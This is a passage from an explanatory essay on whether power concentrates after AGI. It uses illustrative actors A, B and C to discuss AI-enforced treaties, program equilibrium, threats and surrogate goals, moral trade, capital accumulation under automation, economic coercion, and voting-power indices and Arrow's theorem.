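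Mutual dependence can have the same effect. If A will still need something from B later, B can withhold it if A breaks its promise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals made before artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives the example of the European Union, whose members merged functions such as trade policy partly to make war between them less thinkable. It also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly.

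A and B could instead agree to grow in step, each ready to retaliate if the other grows too fast. According to the essay, this works if each can see what the other has, if no single breach can be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped meet the second condition by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could safely strike first. AI could make that condition harder to meet, because one side might secretly build the technology it needs to break away.

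### Programs that can read each other's code

Governments can hide their intentions, but a program has code that others can inspect. In theory, this allows a new type of guarantee.

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, assigns payoffs to two great powers that can each seek either defensive security or domination. If both seek security, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, each ends up with 100 or −100, which averages 0 if the odds are even. Drexler argues that informed, rational leaders would choose security if they had confidence in each other. But with these payoffs, each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the other seeks security, and an average of 0 instead of −100 if the other seeks domination. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which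 individually sensible choices lead to a result both sides would want to avoid.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose both powers submit a program that seeks security if the other program is identical to it, and domination otherwise. Each then gets 95. A power that submitted a different program to gain the extra 5 would get at most 0 on average. So neither has a reason to change its program, and they don't need a court to enforce the agreement.

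Requiring identical code is fragile, because two programs with the same purpose may differ by a comma. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more flexible program that cooperates with a small fixed probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates at random. Every level above then copies that choice, so both cooperate. With a probability of 1 per cent, this takes about 100 levels on average.

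For A and B, the difficulty is connecting the code to the real world. B has to know that the program it has read controls A's army, that A has no other army, and that A can't replace the program once A is stronger. The behaviour of a modern AI system also comes mostly from billions of learned numbers, which people can copy and compare but can't read like a contract. A and B could check that they were running identical models without understanding them, but both would then depend on a model whose behaviour neither could fully predict.

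### Can superintelligence make contracts iron-clad?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts", which would remove the problem of mutual distrust. They leave the argument to MacAskill's companion essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), which draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman.

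The procedure starts with a single power that wants a constitution to last. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building systems that don't. It stores copies of the original AI in several places. As the systems in use learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

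Two countries could do much the same with a treaty. A treaty between A and B would work because A's own army would refuse an order to withhold the 10 units. But B would need to verify that every military and police system in A follows the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if future research let people understand an AI system's goals by examining its internal workings.

Forethought's 2026 essay is more cautious. A might have an AI system punish A for any breach, for example by damaging A's own infrastructure. But B would have to check that the system worked as A claimed, which is the original verification problem again. The mechanisms would also be new and largely untested when the two sides needed them. The essay still leans toward optimism that a high-stakes deal between great powers could be enforced.

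A contract doesn't have to be iron-clad to prevent a war. If B thinks the guarantee has only a 50 per cent chance of holding, A can promise 20 of the later units instead of 10. B still expects 10, and A still expects to keep 70. With a 25 per cent chance, A would have to promise 40. A can't keep raising the promise indefinitely, because a larger promise gives A more reason to break it, and a risk-averse B would want still more. The argument doesn't show that a guarantee would be iron-clad, but A and B only need one that is reliable enough for the size of the promise and in place while B can still fight.

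### When the enforcer holds the power

A and B could also build a separate enforcer together. The 2026 Forethought essay describes the United States and China creating an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to enforce their deal. According to the essay, a world police force has never been feasible mainly because whoever captures an enforcer strong enough to bind everyone can rule everyone. To address this, the essay suggests that the two sides could design the AI systems together and might be able to make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

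But an enforcer that nobody can capture may itself be a concentration of power. In Bostrom's treaty route to a singleton, rival powers agree on common rules to avoid wars and arms races, and set up a body that can enforce the rules against any of them. If nobody can threaten that body, the result is a singleton, even though no one conquered anyone. Bostrom doesn't consider this bad in itself, and argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not. But the outcome for A, B and C would then depend on what the enforcer's rules were and who could change them.

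The more A must give up under the treaty, the stronger the enforcer must be. To uphold a promise of 10 units, the enforcer must be able to impose a loss of more than 10 units on A for cheating, or more than 20 if it would detect cheating only half the time. It must also be able to survive an attack by A, but it doesn't have to be able to defeat A. If the treaty instead gave B half of the later 80 units, the penalty would have to be more than 40. An enforcer that could do that much damage to A could probably do whatever it liked to B and C.

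This is a good reason to give the enforcer a narrow mandate, such as protecting one payment or one border. Forethought suggests limiting some deals to certain kinds of resources. But the joint military in its example would also "otherwise maintain order", and almost any use of force could be described that way.

Splitting control of the enforcer is another possible safeguard. If any two of A, B and C could change its instructions, A and B could turn it against C. If all three had to agree, C would be safe from this, but A could veto fixing any fault that favoured A. Neither rule would help if A had secretly trained the enforcer to obey A in some situations.

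Expiry dates could limit the damage from a badly designed enforcer. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, and Forethought thinks this may have made it easier to sign, because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But B needs its guarantee most when A is strongest. If the guarantee expires before then, B may have as much reason to fight now as it would without one. Even a later date could lead both sides to compete for a stronger position before they renegotiate. So an expiry date suits an enforcer's additional powers better than the guarantee that protects B.

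### Threats and extortion

B could also solve its problem with a threat. Suppose it puts its forces under an AI system that will start a war later unless A hands over 10 units. A would expect 62 units from that war but keeps 70 if it hands over the 10, so it agrees, and B no longer has to attack now. Forethought compares such systems to Dead Hand, the Soviet mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but thinks AI could respond proportionately to small breaches.

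The same system could demand 17 units instead of 10, and A would still do slightly better by agreeing. Anything that lets an actor commit to keeping a promise can also let it commit to carrying out a threat.

Drexler borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. If B says it will attack now unless it gets a guarantee, this is a warning, because B would gain by attacking. A threat is a commitment to do something that its maker would otherwise have no reason to do. Threats are therefore often hard to believe, but better ways to commit would remove this difficulty.

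Suppose A, B and C hold their usual 50, 30 and 20 units, and A threatens to destroy 12 of C's units unless C hands over 8. A would lose 5 units and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so C can reasonably ignore it. But if A has irrevocably put an AI system in charge of the attack, C does better to hand over the 8 units. A then destroys nothing and breaks no promise, but the three actors end up with 58, 30 and 12 units, and the concentration index rises from 0.38 to 0.44.

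C might try to prevent this by irrevocably committing never to pay. If A learns of that commitment before making its threat, it has no reason to make the threat. If both commit before either knows what the other has done, A's system attacks, leaving A with 45 units and C with 8. Rational actors can therefore end up carrying out threats that neither side wanted carried out, especially if each hurries to commit first.

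Moorhouse and MacAskill are most worried about threats against what people value. In their example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. In an ordinary trade, both sides agree that the exchange did no harm.

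One argument is that even a small share of executed threats could destroy much of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to good uses and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If each unit of resources spent on threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the harm cancels about half of the good, and at 99 times as much it cancels all of it.

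Some moral views count good and bad things separately, with an upper limit on the total value of the good and an equally large lower limit for the bad. In a very large future, devoting a small share of resources to bad things might be enough to reach the lower limit, so the total would be zero at best. Threats matter much less on views that have an upper limit but weigh good and bad together and don't give bad things much extra weight. On those views, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future would still be likely, though they say they haven't studied threats in much depth. There is little public research on threats, partly because spreading knowledge of how they work could make them more common.

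Extortion could also shift resources even if nobody carries out a threat. People with strong moral concerns give others something to threaten, and may be unwilling to make threats themselves. They could lose most of what they have to people who care less, as C lost 8 units to A. Potential gains from trading with people who have different values would do little to make up for this loss.

Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes a defence called a surrogate goal. Bob's AI delegate would be designed to care about something harmless, such as whether a meaningless object exists, as much as it cares about animals. Alice could then threaten to create the object instead, and nobody would suffer if she did. Bob would still have to give in or refuse, so this would make threats less harmful when carried out but wouldn't stop extortion. It would also fail if Alice didn't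 believe that the delegate cared about the object.

A treaty could ban threats altogether, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to it or that it would last. A would give up the 8 units it could extort from C, but it might still sign if it feared threats from others. Destroying things often takes fewer resources than making them, so C could probably build a system that threatened A too.

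## Judging whether trade spreads wealth or concentrates it

If A, B and C can rely on each other's promises, and nobody gets ahead by making threats, they can trade. Both sides of a voluntary trade expect to gain from it, so easy, reliable trade can help even the weakest actor, but the gains may be unequal. All three could become many times richer while one of them comes to own most of the world.

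### Moral trade

Some of the most valuable trades may be moral trades, in which people with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea in his 2015 article *Moral Trade*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

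The same essay gives a larger example. Suppose most people want a happy, prosperous version of ordinary life, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy that humanity can reach. Each group would then consider its future close to the best possible. The minority might get this deal even if it started with only 1 per cent of everything, because it could offer its share of the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies that the majority hardly wants.

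Groups can also gain by using the same resources together. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

These gains shrink when both sides value resources linearly and neither minds waiting, as with the AI systems that wanted only paperclips or only staples. The two sides could still gain by finding uses for their galaxies that suit both, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this would happen often, because the best use of a galaxy by each side's values is probably very specific. Similar values can even make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both cared above all about worship but followed different gods, each would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Few people have linear values today, but such values may become more common as people grow so rich that they run out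 of other things to want.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a 2026 defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the total as fixed. Suppose B and C each want as many space probes as possible, and a probe needs one engine and one computer. In a year, B can build 12 engines or 6 computers, and C can build 4 engines or 6 computers. Working alone, B completes 4 probes and C completes 2.4. If C builds only computers and B builds mostly engines, they complete 8 between them. So even parties with linear values can gain from specialising. But this gain comes from differences in skill and would shrink if both eventually had the same mature technology.

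Trade also gives no weight to values whose holders have nothing to offer. Suppose A could spare its digital minds a great deal of suffering at a cost of 1 unit, and C cares enough to pay 2. They can easily make a deal. If C then loses its capacity, the minds need help as much as before but nobody can pay for it. Their own wishes don't affect the price in either case, unless they own something. The same is true of animals and of people not yet born. Goldstein and Salib hope that owners who expect to live for thousands of years will take more interest in the distant future. They accept, however, that selfish owners would prefer investments that benefit only themselves. (Trade also tends to underfund moral public goods, which many people value but nobody would fund alone.)

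### AI delegates and side effects

People never negotiate over many of the side effects of their actions because doing so would cost too much. A delivery company can't bargain over its trucks' fumes with every household they pass. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone an AI delegate that could negotiate such deals for them. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

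In his example, the delegate of someone whose child has asthma asks a diesel truck for a high "clean air fee". The truck's delegate compares the fee with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the delegates drop their fees at once.

Easier negotiation could also help poor people act together. Krier imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming one price for accepting a factory's extra emissions. Homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and the software makes the developer a single offer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same payout and an inflated figure might sink the deal. That argument is weaker if every owner has to agree, because the common payout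 then has to match the highest figure, and whoever enters that figure can still push the price up. Krier's other safeguard is a tax on the price an owner claims, which makes it costly to keep claiming 10 million dollars for an ordinary house.

Starting rights still matter, however good the delegates are. Suppose the factory would gain 5 million dollars by expanding and emitting more. Each of the 10,000 residents would want 1,000 dollars to accept the extra pollution but can afford to pay only 200 to prevent it. If the residents have a right to clean air, they ask for 10 million, which is more than the factory would gain, so it doesn't expand. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents can offer only 2 million, so it expands. Krier acknowledges this effect of wealth and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law, change it through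 democratic politics, and give poorer people vouchers for delegates, though the vouchers help only if those delegates are good enough.

He also wants a state that enforces the deals. If the trucking company refuses to pay the fee, a court has to make it pay. His proposal therefore suits deals within A, B or C better than deals between them.

### Growing richer at different speeds

Suppose that A, B and C stay at peace, trade freely, and earn 20 per cent a year on their assets (all figures are again illustrative). A and B reinvest 60 per cent of their returns and spend the rest, so their assets grow by 12 per cent a year. C reinvests 90 per cent, so its assets grow by 18 per cent. After t years, C's share of the total is

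20 × 1.18ᵗ / (20 × 1.18ᵗ + 80 × 1.12ᵗ)

After 30 years, the total has grown from 100 units to about 5,260, and A and B each own 30 times as much as they did at the start. But C, which began as the weakest of the three, has increased its share from 20 to about 54 per cent, more than A and B combined.

The concentration index shows the problem late. It falls from 0.38 to about 0.35 in the first 14 years because C is catching up, so someone who checked then would conclude that free trade was spreading power. It then rises to 0.41 by year 30. If nothing changes, C owns 90 per cent of everything after about 69 years.

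A does well as a consumer, still spending about twice as much as C in year 30 and more than C until year 45. But C can use its assets to pay for an army or influence an election, while the money A has already spent is no longer available for either.

### Why better markets may concentrate wealth faster

C can also use its patience by trading directly with A, giving A some goods now in exchange for a larger claim on A's future output. Both gain, because A cares more about having things soon, and the trade moves ownership to whoever is willing to wait. This difference in patience is one of the reasons for trade that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to last in a technologically advanced society.

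Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in complete markets, where people can buy contracts that pay out on any possible future event, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Surviving means keeping a share that doesn't dwindle to nothing. A large starting fortune doesn't protect someone who is impatient or wrong.

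To see how accuracy matters, suppose B and C are equally patient and bet each year on an event that has a 60 per cent chance of happening. C knows this, but B thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If both maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, the ratio of C's wealth to B's changes by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in years when the event happens and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in years when it doesn't. Over the long run, the ratio grows by about 2 per cent a year. In a typical century, C goes from owning two-thirds as much as B to owning five times as much.

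In a later paper on asset prices, Blume and Easley add that the conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so patience and good forecasts don't guarantee it. The 2006 result can also fail in incomplete markets. For example, someone who wrongly fears a disaster but can't buy insurance against it may save more and end up richer than a better-informed rival.

AI delegates that could write a contract for any event would bring markets closer to complete, and so could speed up concentration without favouring anyone. If AI advisers also gave everyone equally good forecasts, patience alone would decide who survived. Some friction may be worth keeping for this reason, although it also hurts people who trade sensibly. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, propose a way to compare market structures when traders disagree about the future, including markets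 with borrowing limits or transaction costs.

### Who owns the machines after full automation

The reinvestment example assumes that assets keep earning 20 per cent however many there are, which would have been wrong in the past. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As owners accumulated machines, the workers who operated them became more valuable, so wages rose and returns fell. This limited the concentration of wealth, which the economist Thomas Piketty thought would continue until taxes, wars or wasteful heirs interrupted it. But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, extra machines stay useful and nearly all income goes to their owners.

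The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary homes, which would gain little from automation. For shares in public companies, the coefficient is over 0.9. The highest income coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

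Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines for their underused workers to work with. Trammell and Patel argue that in the long run the world would belong to those who started richest, saved most, and took roughly the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Starting rich helps because large investors can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has risen to 19 per cent, from 8 per cent in 2000.

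Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that owners' share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. Unless labour becomes worthless, a 100 per cent share would require capital to accumulate without limit. Each new machine would then have to earn more than the return savers demand plus the value it loses each year. Fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If they lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, each new machine has to earn more than 33 per cent a year, no matter how many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with owners getting 70 or 80 per cent of income.

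That world would still be very unequal, but lower returns would slow the divergence between A, B and C. If assets returned 5 per cent a year instead of 20, C would have only 28 per cent after 30 years.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that owners can keep what they own. If C came to own most of the factories inside A, it would depend on A's courts and police to uphold its claims, and A might take the factories back.

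### When trade creates dependence

Trade can also shift power without changing who owns what. The economist Albert Hirschman argued this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger summarise his point in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), writing that trade can benefit both sides unequally and that the imbalance is a source of power. They add that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, used here for A, B and C, originally measured the economic power of nations, not firms.

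Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) had already built a model of this kind of power in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A dominant state, or hegemon, threatens to cut off another country's supplies unless that country pays or makes political concessions. The hegemon can demand up to what the country would lose in a cut-off, and in the model it demands all of that. This leaves the country with only its fallback, as when only A could make offers.

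The things that make trade productive also make it hard to go without. A payment system is more useful when everyone is on it, so anyone cut off from the main one is left with smaller, worse systems. The 2026 article extends this reasoning to AI.

How much B would lose depends on what fraction of its costs the input makes up (b), what share of the input A supplies (s), and how easily B can replace one supplier with another (σ, which is higher when this is easier). In a standard version of such a model, with σ above 1, a cut-off leaves B with this fraction of its output:

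(1 − s)^(b / (σ − 1))

Suppose AI services make up a tenth of B's costs and σ is 2. If A supplies half of them, B would lose 2.0 of its 30 units in a cut-off. If A supplies 85 per cent, B would lose 5.2, and at 95 per cent it would lose 7.8. Power grows faster and faster as the supplier nears complete control, which Clayton and colleagues consider the main reason why even a small alternative is valuable. Their example is Russia, which began developing its own payment system after 2014 and suffered less than many expected from the financial sanctions of 2022. (It also kept selling oil and gas, so the payment system can't be the whole explanation.)

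Each country therefore has a good reason to build its own alternatives, but all of them can end up worse off if they do so separately. Every country that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

Suppose a shared network brings A, B and C 4 units a year each. Without it, B and C would get only 1 unit each, so A can take 3 units from each by threatening to cut them off. B and C respond by building national networks, worth 1.5 units to each after costs, and A gets 1.5 from the shared network, which only it still uses. B and C were right to defend themselves, since they would otherwise have been left with 1 unit each. But all three have less than the 4 units they would have had without the threats and the defences.

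A could do better by limiting its own power. If B and C were sure that A would never take more than 1 unit from each, they would stay and keep 3 units each, and A would get 6. Clayton and colleagues see the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization partly as such promises by the United States and other strong states. On this view, an institution can change what everyone gets even though it serves its strongest member. The promise has to be believable, though, because A could get 10 units a year while B and C had no alternative.

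A second dominant power can help too. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival hegemons, A and B, that both sell to countries in between, such as C. If A and B offer C similar technology, each tries to weaken the other's product, for example by withholding chips, and presses C to buy less of it. C may still benefit, because their demands partly cancel out and each gives C an alternative to the other. C can be worse off if A and B sell such different things that they have little reason to contain each other, because it then needs both and neither protects it from the other.

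### Changing the starting point, taxing capital and limiting market power

The simplest remedy seems to be changing what people start with. According to the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets can reach any efficient division of goods, given the right initial redistribution. Goldstein and Salib use both fundamental theorems to argue that even a superintelligent planner couldn't improve on well-functioning markets combined with transfers, except perhaps by costing less to run.

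The right transfer is hard to find. If A, B and C had started with a third each, C would own 71 per cent after 30 years, and the index would be 0.54 instead of 0.41. Leaving C with a third after 30 years would have required cutting its starting share from 20 per cent to between 9 and 10 per cent, and knowing everyone's saving habits in advance.

In its classical form, the theorem also assumes there are no large economies of scale, but a shared AI network would probably have them. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists further conditions for an economy with very capable AI. Institutions have to settle which AI systems have interests that count, and apply the same rule in every relevant context. Nobody may manipulate other people's preferences, because the theorem uses those preferences to judge the result. The rules have to protect some rights directly, since no amount of goods could compensate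 for losing them. Institutions also have to be able to verify the outcome, even when AI systems are far more capable than they are. The argument is purely theoretical, but it gives reasons to doubt that a single transfer at the start would be enough.

A yearly tax can adjust as shares change. Suppose each actor pays 5 per cent of its assets every year into a fund that divides the money equally among the three, and each adds what it receives to its assets. If nobody changes how much they save, C's share is 49 per cent after 30 years and eventually levels off at about 57 per cent, instead of approaching 100.

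| Illustrative case, after 30 years | Shares of A, B, C (per cent, rounded) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28, 17, 54 | 0.41 |
| Equal thirds at the start | 15, 15, 71 | 0.54 |
| Yearly tax of 5 per cent, shared equally | 27, 24, 49 | 0.37 |
| Nobody may reinvest more than 60 per cent | 50, 30, 20 | 0.38 |
| No intervention, but A is the saver instead of C | 83, 10, 7 | 0.70 |

Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth and that owners could escape it by investing elsewhere. Higher returns let owners shift their wealth faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Having twice as much there as in the other country takes about eight years if capital returns 5 per cent, but only about two if it returns 20. Land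 can't move, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for at most about 5 per cent of world income, so taxing them would do little to limit inequality for now.

Albrecht thinks a capital tax would mostly hurt workers. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means they will fund only machines that earn at least 8 per cent before tax. They therefore fund fewer machines, and wages fall. Even a worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could spend their money instead of saving it. This objection is serious while most people still live on wages, but much weaker once wages are close to zero, because there is little left to lose and payments funded by the tax could be most people's main income.

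Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year. If nobody could reinvest more than 60 per cent of their returns, A, B and C would stay at 50, 30 and 20. This would stop C from taking over, but it would also make A's lead permanent, because a limit on saving protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about early leads. Rockefeller's Standard Oil and Carnegie's steel business were once dominant, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, that hoarding a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and that democracies can break up firms that become too powerful. The point about substitutes is good, but selling a resource doesn't make its owner poorer. An owner who sells an oil field at a fair price has the money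 instead. Standard Oil was also a company inside a state that could break it up.

A court inside A could do the same to a firm that owned most of the country's data centres. But no court can break up A itself, so B and C, as its customers, would have to limit its market power. They could agree to get no more than 85 per cent of their AI services from A. If A now supplies 95 per cent, the most it could demand from B would fall from 7.8 units to 5.2.

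## Choosing how preferences are counted

B and C can limit what they buy from A only if they agree on the limit. Actors who decide something together need a rule for combining their preferences into one decision (economists call this preference aggregation). Many of these rules give each actor a number of votes, but an actor's share of the votes can differ a lot from its influence over the result.

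### Votes and voting power

The lawyer John Banzhaf measured this difference in a 1965 article, *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, he used his measure to show that the voting system of New York's Nassau County Board of Supervisors was unfair. New York's courts accepted the measure, according to Walther's *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*.

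To calculate the Banzhaf index, we list every winning coalition, meaning every group with enough votes to pass a motion. A member is critical if the group would lose without it. Each actor's voting power is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all actors.

Suppose A, B and C have votes in proportion to their capacity, so 50, 30 and 20, and a motion needs 51 (all figures for the three actors are again illustrative):

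- A and B together have 80 votes, and both are critical.
- A and C have 70, and both are critical.
- All three have 100, and only A is critical, because B and C have just 50 without it.
- B and C have 50 and lose.

A is critical three times out of five, so it has 60 per cent of the voting power. B and C have 20 per cent each, although B has more votes than C.

If A loses one vote to B, B and C can win with 51 votes. Any two actors can then pass a motion, and nobody is critical when all three vote together, so each has a third of the power. Changing the quota, the number of votes needed to pass a motion, can have equally large effects.

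| Votes (A, B, C) | Quota | Winning coalitions | Voting power (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 51 | AB, AC, ABC | 60, 20, 20 |
| 49, 31, 20 | 51 | AB, AC, BC, ABC | 33, 33, 33 |
| 49, 31, 20 | 67 | AB, AC, ABC | 60, 20, 20 |
| 49, 31, 20 | 70 | AB, ABC | 50, 50, 0 |
| 49, 31, 20 | 100 | ABC | 33, 33, 33 |

A quota of 67, which might seem to protect small actors, gives A back its 60 per cent. At 70, C's votes can never change the result. Luxembourg was once in this position. The blog post *Voting power* describes an early European voting system in which West Germany had about 160 times Luxembourg's population but only four times its votes. Even so, Luxembourg's single vote could never be decisive, because a motion needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number.

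The index treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, which they rarely are. If A and B always agree, C has no influence under any of these rules except unanimity. The other well-known measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, counts how often each actor turns a losing coalition into a winning one, across all the orders in which actors could join. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls the two comparable but not equivalent. In the first row of the table, the Shapley–Shubik index gives A 67 per cent instead of 60.

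Unanimity makes the three actors equal by giving each a veto, which also protects the status quo. If each actor independently had an even chance of supporting a motion, half of all motions would pass under majority rule, but only one in eight under unanimity. C could block a plan to take its power stations, and A could block any plan to reduce its lead.

### One decision under five rules

Voting is only one way to combine preferences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) explains that a social welfare function ranks decisions by how desirable they are to a group. It could rank them by the group's total utility, for example, or by the Nash product.

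Suppose A, B and C jointly control a new energy source in space and have to choose one of five plans for it. If they don't choose one, nobody gains anything. A has 10 per cent of the people, B has 30 and C has 60, and everyone votes for whatever benefits their own side. Gains are measured in units of capacity, which all three value linearly. Any of them can lose capacity when cheap energy lets a rival take its customers.

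| Plan | Gains (A, B, C) | Total | Index afterwards | Rule that leads to this plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 100, −5, −5 | 90 | 0.65 | Maximise total utility |
| A and B share | 50, 30, −10 | 70 | 0.47 | Votes weighted by capacity, quota 51 |
| Mostly to A | 45, 5, 5 | 55 | 0.45 | Vetoes, if only A makes proposals |
| Everything to C | −10, −5, 45 | 30 | 0.38 | One person, one vote |
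| Equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 0.35 | Maximise the Nash product |

Every row has the same actors and plans, so the rule alone accounts for the variation in the concentration index, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.65. This is the clearest way an institution could matter, provided everyone obeys it.

Maximising total utility gives the most unequal result because A makes the best use of the energy. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, a short account of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, accepts that this rule can require extreme sacrifices and inequality, but explains that it follows from a few reasonable-looking assumptions. One is that a group should be indifferent between two options if every member is. Harsanyi's original theorem allowed some people's utility to count for more than others', and the choice of weights can determine the outcome. If C's utility counted three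 times as much as A's or B's, the weighted total would be highest if C got everything.

If the actors could make binding payments, they could all do better by giving the energy to A. A could then pay B and C 35 units each, leaving everyone with a gain of 30. The voting rule would still affect the payments. Under one person, one vote, C could demand a gain of at least 45, because it could get that without A's agreement.

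The timing of a bargain can matter as much as the formula. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that if people bargained by Nash's rule today, many might get most of what they want from ordinary goods, which they value less as they get more of them. Once people are very rich, they may care mainly about things they always want more of, and so be much harder to satisfy.

### Arrow's theorem

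Each of the five rules has an obvious fault, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there are limits to how good any rule can be. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
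- It always produces an ordering from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between only two options, no rule meets all of these conditions.

Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each and could use the energy for factories, research or defence. A ranks them factories, research, defence; B ranks them research, defence, factories; and C ranks them defence, factories, research. Factories then beat research, research beats defence, and defence beats factories, each by two votes to one.

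In such a case, whoever sets the agenda can get their favourite. If A chairs the meeting, it can hold the vote between research and defence first. Research wins that vote, then loses to factories, which A prefers. C could get defence by starting with factories against research, and B could get research by starting with defence against factories.

A society can avoid Arrow's result by relaxing one of his conditions or using more information than rankings. The theorem therefore does not make government by the will of the people an incoherent idea, although some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that it does. Majority voting works well, for example, when the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If A, B and C want to spend 5, 10 and 20 units on a shared defence, a majority prefers 10 to any other amount.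 The economist Duncan Black proved that such preferences never produce a cycle, and Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the cyclical preferences do not fit this pattern however the options are lined up.

Arrow also left out how strongly people prefer one option to another, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Maximizing total utility requires comparing utility between people, whereas maximizing the Nash product doesn't, because rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change which option wins. Both rules use more information than rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them, but they give people a reason to misreport their preferences. AI delegates could describe preferences in far more detail, and perhaps also exaggerate them more skilfully.

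Arrow's conditions also don't guarantee that a rule spreads power. His ban on dictators excludes only rules under which one party always gets its way, so it allows rules under which one party nearly always does.

### When majorities ban what minorities value

Majority rule doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each, and A and B would each gain 1 unit of utility by banning something worth 30 units to C. The ban passes, and total utility falls by 28. Forethought considers this a serious obstacle to a good future. In its example of a moral trade, most people keep the Milky Way while a small minority gets the distant galaxies. A majority that could vote to take the Milky Way and also ban the use of other galaxies would have much less reason to trade.

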